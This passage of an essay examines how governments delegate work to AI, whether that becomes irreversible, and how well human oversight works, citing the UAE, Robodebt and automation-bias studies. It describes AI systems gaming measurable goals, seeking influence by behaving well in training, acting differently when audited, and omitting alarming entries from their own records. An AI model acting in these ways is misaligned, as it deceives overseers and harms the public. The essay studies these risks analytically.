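Avasthi objects to the principle of the cap, which makes the amount of science entering the record each month depend on how much time volunteers have and no longer on how much science people do. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a careful researcher who works fast with AI loses a slot with each rejection. Like any limit on numbers, the cap turns away good work along with bad. But it let arXiv keep humans making the decisions without finding more moderators.

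Many government offices could not copy arXiv, because people who qualify for a benefit usually have a legal right to claim it, while nobody has a legal right to post a paper on arXiv. An office that capped the number of claims it read would be breaking the law. It could check identities, charge for some kinds of application or ask the legislature for simpler rules. Otherwise, it has to hire more people, let the queue grow or use AI to read AI-written applications.

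That last choice can turn into a race between faster processing and a growing number of claims. Suppose an AI halves the staff time per claim, and the number of claims then grows by 40% a year, as arXiv's submissions did. After two years the office has 1.96 times as many claims, and its staff are almost as busy as before. Benefits claims are unlikely to grow that fast for long, because each person can claim a given benefit only once, but there is no such limit on objections to building projects, requests for documents or comments on proposed rules. Some of the extra work would also be worthwhile, because it would come from people who were entitled to help but had been unable to manage the forms.

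### What governments have delegated

Almost every government in the OECD now uses AI in some form. Earlier tools answered questions or supported decisions, but *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a newer kind, AI agents, which act on a government's behalf. The working group thinks that agents could be of real value to the public but that their abilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep them safe and trustworthy. This is the group's own view, not the OECD's official position, but it carries some weight because the members are officials from several countries whose governments are facing decisions about agents.

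The four stages of the benefits office help show how far particular governments have gone in delegating work to software. In the first stage, software drafts letters. In the second it recommends decisions, in the third it makes decisions that can be appealed, and in the fourth it sets the rules.

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Computer Weekly called the plan one of the boldest commitments to AI in any public sector. The Dubai Media Office's official announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, names the sheikh who oversees the programme and the minister who runs it, but it does not name anyone who can overrule an agent or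 explain how a citizen could appeal.

It also describes how the government will assess its ministers' performance for two years, based on whether they can adopt the new systems and how quickly they do so. A minister who suspended a faulty agent to find out what had gone wrong might be right to do so, but would look slow in the assessment.

UAE officials have described the role of people in different ways. A progress review in May repeated the aim of autonomous decisions, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. In August, more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop on using agents in strategy, foresight and policy, with the slogan "Human leads, AI enables", according to the news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). In September, the government introduced an AI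 adviser to the Cabinet, according to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026). An adviser belongs to the second stage because ministers can reject its recommendations.

In late November the plan was still at an early stage. The Cabinet had just approved a strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, and the government had named its first 17 technology partners. The strategy's main targets are to train 80,000 employees, halve the time that government operations take, and improve the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90% (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). The last target presumably means fewer errors, perhaps 0.5% where there used to be 5%, since an office that already gets 95% of its decisions right cannot become 90% more accurate. None of these targets concerns how often officials review or reverse an agent's decisions.

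"Half of government" could also mean very different things. A ministry with 100 tasks could meet the target with little loss of control by handing agents the 50 simplest, such as sending reminders and booking appointments. If the 50 included deciding who gets a residence permit, the ministry would have reached the third stage or gone past it.

**Albania.** In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to software called Diella. Until then it had helped citizens get documents from a government website, which is first-stage work. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts and free them from corruption. The title gave Diella no legal power, because the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

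That December, prosecutors had the director of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging contracts. The case has not shown that anyone tampered with Diella, but it points to a weakness in the plan, because the people who write the software's criteria or enter the bids can still be bribed.

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini model to draft regulations. The department wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Its top lawyer told staff that the rules did not have to be perfect, only good enough.

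Drafting a safety rule seems like the first stage, but a mistake in it can affect everyone who boards a plane, whereas a mistake in a letter affects one claimant. People still have several chances to catch a mistake in a rule. Officials can rewrite the draft, the White House reviews important rules, and the department must usually publish a proposal and consider public comments before the rule takes effect. A court can also strike it down. How well these checks work depends on whether the department's lawyers have time to read closely, and faster drafting gives them more to read. If the public used AI to write comments and the department used AI to summarise them, people on both sides might read very little.

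In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a visit to a doctor. Prescribing is not itself governance, but the state decides who may prescribe, and Utah has set out unusually clearly how human oversight will shrink. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then on the AI decides, and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, then checks a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

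If the physician finds no serious mistakes in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be close to 3%, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 patients without one (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the same reasoning puts the limit at about 0.6%. Either rate may be acceptable for a short list of skin creams, where most mistakes do little harm, but a state that used the same thresholds for heart drugs would be taking a much larger risk.

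| System | What it does | Closest stage | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates' Cabinet adviser | Advises ministers | Recommends decisions | The Cabinet |
| Emirates' AI agents (planned) | Run half of federal operations | Decides, in at least some cases | Not named in the April 2026 announcement |
| Albania's Diella (2025) | Helps citizens to get documents | Drafts letters | The prime minister |
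| US Department of Transportation's use of Gemini | Drafts regulations | Drafts letters, but with far wider effects | Officials, the White House and the courts |
| Utah's acne pilot | Prescribes from a short list | Recommends, then decides | A physician, at first before the prescription and later after it |

None of these systems clearly sets binding rules by itself, which is what the software does in the fourth stage. The Emirates' plan comes closest because it extends to strategy and policy.

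### Why they delegated

Kaczynski expected people to hand decisions to machines because the decisions had become too complex for human minds, but the governments in these cases mostly gave other reasons. In its announcement, the Emirates' government promised lower costs, higher productivity and faster services, and boasted that the country would be the first to use AI agents on this scale. When the Cabinet approved FedAI in November, the stated aim was speed and efficiency, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Rama's stated reason was corruption, which is more a problem of honesty than of complexity.

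The Emirates' Cabinet was simplifying its procedures at the same time. At the April meeting it adopted a code for government services under the heading "Zero Bureaucracy", which replaces differing approaches with one set of standards. A government that can simplify its own procedures still has alternatives to AI.

Staff cuts probably mattered in the American case. ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation had lost almost 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. A department with fewer lawyers can obviously use software that drafts rules, but the government had created much of that shortage. This fits the weaker version of the argument from complexity, in which governments turn to AI because they are unwilling to pay for staff.

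The reasons governments give for using AI are not always the real ones, and complexity could be an underlying cause. If rules overlap more every year, each permit takes longer and the queue grows. A minister who then complains about slow service is describing an effect of complexity, even without mentioning it. The OECD working group notes that people expect public services to be fast, simple and responsive. Complicated rules make those expectations harder to meet.

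So far, governments have mostly started by delegating tasks that people can handle well, involving documents, first drafts and skin creams. If complexity were the main reason to delegate, the strongest case would be for delegating the decisions people find hardest. Governments may be starting with easy tasks only because mistakes there do less damage, and may intend to move on to harder ones. The Emirates' plans for strategy and policy, which have a deadline in April 2028, will be an early test of whether they do.

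## Whether dependence and competition make delegation irreversible

Utah could end its acne pilot tomorrow, and patients would go back to seeing a doctor. The United Arab Emirates could still cancel its plan for AI agents. According to the fifth premise of the argument from complexity, governments will eventually lose this freedom, because people will be unable to check or withdraw the AI systems that govern them. Dependence could make it ruinous to switch the systems off, and competition could put any government that tried at a disadvantage.

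### The cost of switching off

The invented society from the discussion of diminishing returns can illustrate dependence. Its C units of complexity brought a total benefit of 100√C. When each unit cost 10 to run, the society did best with 25 units, which gave a net benefit of 250. A discovery that halved the cost per unit raised the best number of units to 100 and the net benefit to 500. Suppose that this discovery is AI.

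If the society grows to 100 units and then loses its AI, each unit costs 10 again. Its institutions still bring a benefit of 1,000 but now cost 1,000 to run, so the net benefit is zero. The society is worse off than before it had AI, although every unit it added was worth more than it cost at the time.

| Complexity (C) | Net benefit with AI | Net benefit if the AI is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 375 | 250 |
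| 49 | 455 | 210 |
| 64 | 480 | 160 |
| 81 | 495 | 90 |
| 100 | 500 | 0 |

Losing its AI would reduce the society's net benefit to zero only if it had grown to 100 units. The last units add very little benefit and create much of the danger. A society that stopped at 64 units would have 96% of the greatest possible net benefit, and it would still have a net benefit of 160 if it lost its AI.

The example also assumes that the society can't simplify. If it could close 75 of its 100 units as soon as the AI failed, it would be back at 250, where it started. In practice, closing offices takes years, and people would by then rely on them. But the damage would be permanent only if something prevented the society from ever simplifying.

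The more useful the AI is, the more a society loses without it. If AI cut the cost of a unit of complexity only to 7.5, the best level of complexity would be about 44, and losing the AI at that level would reduce the net benefit from 333 to 222. If AI cut the cost to 4, the best level would be about 156, and losing the AI would leave the society with a deficit of more than 300.

These figures assume that all the AI disappears at once and that people can then do the work at the old cost. A government with several suppliers could replace one that failed. If staff had lost their skills, though, the work would cost more than before. At a cost of 12 a unit, a society with 100 units would run a deficit of 200.

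People can depend completely on a technology without handing governance over to it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. A city without electricity for a month would be in desperate trouble, but electricity does not govern the city. A handover happens only when people depend on a system that also makes decisions they cannot change.

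### Why governments need people

Governments depend on people too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve people in large part because of this dependence, and that AI could end it. Their argument has six claims.

1. The economy, culture and the state broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
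3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can lobby against laws that would protect them.
6. If several systems go wrong together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and might not survive.

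No AI has to rebel or disobey for this to happen. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues' discussion of states focuses on taxes, the security forces and the law. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. Suppose a government collects $60 billion a year in wage taxes, so that a general strike costs it $5 billion a month. If AI takes over most of the work and wage taxes fall to $12 billion, while taxes on AI companies make up the difference, the same strike costs $1 billion a month. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to "rentier states", which get most of their money from sources such as oil and have less need to listen to their citizens.

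Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the families it recruits from risks a coup. Automated forces would remove both dangers to the government. Officials and judges also use their own judgement when they apply laws. If AI systems drafted and interpreted laws instead, the law might become too complicated for anyone to use without AI.

This account adds a political obstacle to the economic one in the square-root example. People might want an AI system withdrawn and be able to cope without it, but fail to get it withdrawn because the government no longer needs anything from them.

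In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi agrees with most of the argument but objects that existing systems are often terrible at giving people what they want. Many dictatorships have treated people very badly while relying on their work. Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not claim these systems always give people what they want, and that they take no position on whether the systems are just. They argue only that AI would make the systems less responsive than they are now. That reply is fair, but it means people in badly governed countries have less influence to lose. The objection still offers little comfort, because institutions that fail to fix familiar problems are unlikely to stop a new and gradual one.

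Political influence also depends less on paying taxes than the argument implies. thezvi doubts that the link is crucial and puts more weight on people's ability to strike or rebel. Retired people pay little tax on wages but have a lot of influence in many democracies because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues, which suggests that a state with strong institutions can receive such income without ignoring its citizens. But Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals and army. No state has ever been able to do without its people entirely, so nobody has seen what such a state would do.

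Others expect people to stay in control because they will own the AI. thezvi attributes this view to the economist Tyler Cowen and replies that owners will let their systems act alone because it is more efficient, and that owners who refuse will lose to those who don't. Ownership may also be a poor defence during rapid change. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. But in that case power passed to other people. If a few owners kept control of their AI systems, a tiny elite would rule, which Kaczynski described as an alternative to rule by machines.

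Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment is not certain and people can still intervene, for example by taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions or building AI "delegates" that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because people have more reason to get around a limit when they lose more by following it. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

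### Bad measures, opaque systems and lost capacity

*What failure looks like* (2019), an influential essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes another way people could lose control. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly. Reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and persuading voters that a law works is easier than writing one that does. Christiano expects AI to widen this gap until easily measured goals determine society's course.

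Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year and 200 of the claimants complain. The office tells its software to reduce complaints. The software could halve the number of wrong refusals, which would reduce complaints to 100. Or it could make the complaint form so long that only 40 people finish it. The second method would reduce complaints more, but it wouldn't correct any of the wrong refusals.

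The office could fix this by having staff re-decide a random sample of claims, which would reveal the errors whether or not anyone complained. Christiano accepts that people will correct bad measures for a while, but he thinks they will eventually fail to, because finding the flaws will become too hard for unaided people, and the systems that help them will also pursue something measurable. This is the least certain step in his argument, because it requires every way of checking outcomes, including random sampling, to stop working as systems become more capable.

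The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would behave well in training, because good behaviour is how it gains influence. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce one. If training did produce such systems, and society had automated its police, bureaucracy and army, leaders might give an order and find that nothing happened. This would be active loss of control, because the systems would take control for themselves, and human control could end suddenly even if the dependence had built up slowly.

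In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He argues that a government may legitimately coerce people only if they can take part in its decisions and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding, so it threatens the government's legitimacy even if the decisions are good.

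Danaher gives the example of a type of Amazon warehouse in which an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so books may sit next to kitchen goods. This wastes less room than the old shelves did, but workers can't find anything without the algorithm. Going back would be possible but expensive. If a warehouse held a million items and each took 30 seconds to move, sorting them would take about 8,300 hours, or a week's work for about 208 people. The owner would have to pay for that labor upfront and then run a less efficient warehouse, so each year there is a good reason to keep the algorithm.

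Danaher thinks resisting algocracy would be difficult, because the technology is everywhere and often hidden, and perhaps wrong, because removing it would mean giving up real benefits. An algorithm that selects tax returns for audit might catch more evasion than understaffed officials could and, if carefully designed, might also be less prejudiced. Human bureaucracies may often be just as hard to understand, and Danaher's argument applies to them too, since he also rejects rule by experts whose reasons the public cannot follow. But people can at least question an expert, while many machine learning systems produce outputs without explanations.

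Sahoo (2026) tries to join these worries into a single causal chain in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. In this account, AI systems first direct attention and money to whatever is most visible and upsetting. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive by comparison, so institutions bypass it. Experts in long-term problems leave or move to emergency work. Eventually, people lack the skill and standing to challenge the AI's decisions, and the AI keeps the values its designers gave it even as people's values change, while elections continue but decide little.

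In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls to the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with common safeguards such as registers where people can contest decisions. These figures come from a mathematical model and are not forecasts based on observed institutions. If the model is built to make lost capacity hard to rebuild, it will produce a point of no return. Sahoo also proposes remedies that he thinks could preserve human control, including constitutionally protected budgets for prevention and a rule that people must deliberate on some decisions themselves. If these would work, irreversible delegation is avoidable. Reversing delegation depends above all on whether governments ever pay to rebuild human capacity once they have lost it, and Australia's experience offers some evidence.

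### When rivals force the choice

A government might accept all these warnings and still delegate because it fears a rival. For example, two states, A and B, might each choose between restraining their use of AI in government and delegating freely. In the table, the first number is how well A does and the second is how well B does.

| | B restrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
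| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by delegating. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains, and 2 instead of 1 if B delegates. B is in the same position, so both delegate and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Because delegating gives a state an advantage of only 1, an expected loss greater than 1 reverses the result, provided the delegating state bears the loss. Suppose delegation carries a 4% chance of a failure that would reduce the state's payoff by 30. The expected loss is 1.2, so each state does better by restraining itself, whatever the other does. With a 3% chance, the expected loss is 0.9 and both delegate. Nobody can estimate such a risk to within one percentage point, and a government that wants the advantage may guess low.

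The result also changes if one state's failure also harms the other. Suppose a failure, still 4% likely, lowers each state's payoff by 15. A state then expects to lose only 0.6 from its own delegation, so it delegates. When both delegate, each also bears the other's risk, and its expected payoff is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. Military AI could be like this, since one side's malfunction might start a war that hurts both.

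States that face the same choice every year can sometimes keep an agreement not to delegate. Suppose each state responds to a breach by delegating from then on. Restraint has a payoff of 3 a year, while a breach has a payoff of 4 in the first year and 2 a year afterwards. A state then does at least as well by keeping the agreement if, each year, the rivalry has at least a 50% chance of continuing for another year. If a breach goes unnoticed for its first two years, the required chance rises to about 71%. Software is harder to inspect than missile silos, so slow detection could be a serious problem.

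The game fits defence best. A country that needs an hour to approve its response to an attack may lose to one that needs a minute, and no higher authority can enforce restraint on both. Finance is also highly competitive, as algorithmic trading shows, but firms in one country share a regulator. When the SEC introduced price bands, they applied to every exchange, so no exchange lost business to a rival by obeying them. Competition between financial centres is harder to control because each has its own regulator.

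Pensions and courts are very different. If B lets AI decide pension claims, A's pensioners are no worse off, so A can decide on the merits whether to do the same. A may still face indirect pressure, because a cheaper government can charge lower taxes. But if running pensions and courts takes 1% of national income and AI halves that, B saves 0.5% of its income, which would give it little power over A. The threat would be greater if delegation across the whole economy made B grow faster. An extra percentage point of growth a year would make B's economy about 40% larger after 35 years than it would otherwise have been, and B could spend some of the difference on weapons.

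Kulveit and colleagues identify another incentive to delegate, which would exist even without foreign rivals. AI officials would not take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders out of conscience, so a ruler who wants more control may prefer them. This incentive could be strongest in the courts and the police, where competition between states is weak.

### Systems that governments withdrew

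Real withdrawals are a better test of irreversibility than games and simulations. One of the best documented is that of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. The scheme used automation far simpler than modern AI. It compared people's reported earnings with tax records to recover benefits the government thought it had overpaid.

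The tax records gave income for a whole year, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the scheme averaged annual income over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits in the second half, they would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming. The scheme could then demand repayment of benefits that the person had been entitled to.

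By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. The government kept it for almost three more years. During that time, several oversight bodies investigated and a tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Canberra Daily's *revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* reports that Australia's anti-corruption watchdog later found that a senior official had misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017, but that the watchdog did not refer the finding to prosecutors.

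Legal action ended the scheme. Affected people brought test cases, and in 2019 the Federal Court ruled it unlawful. The first class action began in November that year, and a year later the government agreed to repay A$751 million with A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*. InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023) reports that the scheme had by then wrongly taken money from 381,000 people. Mothers told the royal commission into the scheme about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. On the day the commission reported, the prime minister quoted its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

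Robodebt also lost the government money. The government had expected the scheme to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to AAP's *robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. After further lawsuits, the total cost had passed A$2.4 billion by June 2026 (SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)).

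Australia then rebuilt some of its human capacity. The minister responsible said in 2023 that the government had created thousands of permanent public service jobs to put "the 'human' back into human services", InDaily Queensland reports. This counts against Sahoo's claim that rational institutions will not make such an investment, but it took a scandal, a change of government and a public inquiry. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, give people a clear way to seek review, and consider a body to audit the systems.

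The Dutch childcare benefits scandal followed a similar course. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which benefit claims to check for errors and fraud. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. Officials then often demanded that a family repay its whole allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a minor paperwork mistake. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and many fell deep into debt.

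The Dutch national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing the authority, and it stopped using the model in 2020. A parliamentary inquiry that December called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021. But much of the harm came from officials, who applied a harsh reading of the law that the highest administrative court supported until 2019. Switching off the model would not have helped a parent whom officials were already pursuing.

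In both countries, about three years passed between strong public criticism and withdrawal. Most of the people who forced the change worked outside the agencies, and they succeeded because courts, newspapers and parliaments were still independent of the systems being challenged. If the same AI had advised the agency, the court and the newspaper, its mistakes might have looked correct to all three.

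These systems may be poor guides to stronger AI for other reasons too. Anyone with a payslip could see that Robodebt's averaging was wrong, but a subtle error in a capable system might take specialists years to find. Robodebt also lost money, so the government gave up little by ending it. A system that saved billions and was right 99% of the time would have many more defenders, including the people it served well, even if it got 100,000 of its ten million cases wrong each year. Somebody also discovered the harm that each of the real systems caused, so they are weak evidence of how many faulty systems remain in use.

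More capable AI systems are not always harder to switch off. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic in 2026 to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, and the company disabled them for every customer within hours. It could act quickly because it ran the models on computers it controlled. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies. Customers could still use older models or switch to other companies, so the episode does not show what happens when an entire society has to do without AI.

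### Does technology set the course?

The argument about irreversibility draws on an older dispute over technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society whatever people want. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner defended a moderate version. He argued that inventions come in a fairly fixed order, because each requires earlier knowledge and skills, and that a society's machines influence how it organises work. But he thought technology had this much power only while capitalism had freed technical change and the institutions for guiding it were still weak. By his reasoning, stronger institutions would make a handover of governance to AI less likely.

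The political theorist Langdon Winner thought that people give technology much of its power by not paying attention. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he described "reverse adaptation", in which people change their goals to suit the tools they have. A benefits office does this if it starts judging its work by how many claims its software can process in an hour instead of whether families have enough to live on. Winner later described people as sleepwalking through such changes, but he thought they could avoid this. He suggested temporarily disconnecting parts of a technological system to learn how much people depended on it and whether they wanted it back. A benefits office could do this by running one branch without its software for a month.

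Competition could produce much the same result as determinism, even if no inner logic in the machines drives it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argues that people may be free to make uncompetitive choices for a time, but economic and military rivalry limits what survives in the long run. This argument is the prisoner's dilemma on a larger scale and has the same weak points. It applies where rivals can defeat those who hold back, and it can fail if delegating has more drawbacks than benefits or if the rivals can enforce an agreement.

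In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call the belief that superintelligent AI will sweep aside every social obstacle determinism. They find it among the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend on people and organisations, which change more slowly. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials still take years. They would ask how to make trials faster rather than protect every such obstacle, and they want governments to reform their institutions and prepare society to withstand harm from AI.

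In the same essay, they announced a new research organisation devoted to these questions, so they have a stake in the view that institutions matter. But the history of government technology largely supports their view. Governments adopt new systems slowly, and a slow handover gives people more chances to notice it and object.

A slow process can still be hard to reverse, and Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be gradual. Institutions can also be as slow to abandon a system as to adopt one. Australian officials kept Robodebt for almost three years after the public had turned against it, although they faced no foreign competition and had no savings to protect.

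## What human oversight can and cannot check

The Australian government took years to end the Robodebt scheme, even though its error was easy to recognise. The fifth premise of the argument from complexity includes a harder case, in which people cannot tell whether a system's decisions are right. How likely this is depends on what overseers need to check and how they check it.

Human oversight can mean approving each of an AI system's decisions before it takes effect, watching the system as it runs and being able to intervene, auditing its decisions afterwards, or setting the rules it must follow. The table shows how a benefits office might do each.

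| Form of oversight | What people do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approving | A caseworker signs every decision before the office acts on it | There are too many decisions, or the caseworker signs without reading |
| Watching | Staff follow the daily totals of payments and refusals and can halt the software | The harm does not change the totals, or happens before anyone can react |
| Auditing | Staff re-decide some of last month's claims | Errors are rare, hard to recognise or impossible to undo |
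| Setting rules | The legislature decides who qualifies and what the software may decide | Nobody checks whether the software follows the rules |

Many arrangements combine these forms. Utah's acne pilot, for example, moves from approval to auditing as the AI builds a track record. *Delegation Without Living Governance*, a 2026 paper, argues that leaders who approve only the goals keep authority only in name if a system takes thousands of unreviewed steps to reach them. That seems too strong, because ministers have long set goals for officials whose daily work they never see, though they do need someone to check the results.

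### The arithmetic of checking

Having people approve every decision becomes unaffordable as the number of decisions grows. If a careful review takes six minutes, reviewing a million decisions a year takes 100,000 hours, or 61 full-time staff at about 1,640 hours each. A national benefits agency could easily employ that many. A billion decisions would need about 61,000 staff, more than the US Department of Transportation employed before its recent cuts.

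Overseeing decisions takes fewer people than making them, but the overseers see much less. An employee who oversees a million decisions a year has about six seconds for each, so they can follow totals but not individual cases.

Auditing a random sample avoids the problem of scale, because the size of the sample depends on how common errors are and hardly at all on how many decisions the system makes. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n decisions contains at least one error is

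1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which reaches 95% when n is 299. About 300 cases are therefore enough, whether the system makes a million decisions or a billion. The table gives the sample needed for rarer errors, again at six minutes a case.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Sample for a 95% chance of including an error | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 300 |
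| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 30,000 |

Finding a single error does not show how common errors are, but checking a sample of cases gives an estimate. If auditors find three errors in 300 cases, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. That is precise enough for an office to judge whether it has a serious problem, and it can check more cases if it needs a better estimate.

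Sampling works badly for rare disasters. Suppose ambulance dispatch software makes a fatal mistake once in 100,000 calls. Auditors would have to review about 300,000 calls to be fairly sure of finding one such mistake. That would take 18 people a full year, and they would find the mistake only after the patient had died. Concentrating on the most dangerous calls would speed up the search, but only if the auditors knew which calls those were.

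Checking a sample of decisions also fails if reviewers can't recognise errors, and a larger sample won't help. Under Ashby's law, overseers can ignore many differences between decisions, but they must be able to tell wrong ones from right ones.

A system that behaves differently when someone is checking it can defeat an audit too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution during the test, so testing more cars in the same laboratory would not have exposed the fraud. Sampling real decisions after the system has made them is safer than a staged test, because the system cannot adjust its behaviour for the ones auditors later choose. But the auditors still rely on records of those decisions, and an AI agent that writes its own records could leave out anything that would alarm them.

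### How often reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, makes it harder for reviewers to spot errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast X-rays and rate how suspicious each one looked. The radiologists saw a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI, which the researchers had made wrong in 12 cases. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in 20% of cases and the most experienced in 46%.

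Other experiments had similar results. Walter (2023), a policy brief on the European Union's AI law, cites an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, reports that professional pilots in flight simulators made errors around 55% of the time in some scenarios where the information they needed to catch the machine's mistake was available. Experience helped the radiologists, but even the best of them were wrong more than half the time when the machine was wrong.

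Governments have made human reviewers their main protection against bad algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made by machines alone, 14 required that officials keep their discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people could do what these policies required.

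The reviewers Green describes do not always accept the machine's recommendations. London police judged a face recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were, but American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial. The judges also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer did not reliably help, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong answers more.

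Human reviewers can make decisions worse by overriding software. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. If a reviewer reverses 20 of the wrong decisions but also 30 of the right ones, 60 claimants end up with the wrong result. When the only choices are to pay or refuse, overriding reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors, perhaps because they also had the caller's account of the family. Much of his evidence concerns fairly simple risk scores and predates the spread of language models. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems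 with algorithm oversight* (2025). Some of the failures may therefore come from too little time, which a government can fix by hiring more overseers.

An office can also reduce automation bias by having staff re-decide a sample of claims without seeing the software's answer. It could measure how many errors its ordinary reviewers catch by secretly planting some, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into the pictures that security staff see. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the office would need to sample about 500 cases instead of 300 to have a 95% chance of noticing an error rate of 1%.

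How often reviewers agree with the software is a much poorer measure of oversight. If the software is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 99% of the time. Yet some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping.

Green also objects that human oversight gives officials an excuse when an algorithm fails. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the officials who buy such a system are more responsible for the result than the officers who use it. He would require agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm suits its task and that the planned human oversight works. Agencies could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the case for it.

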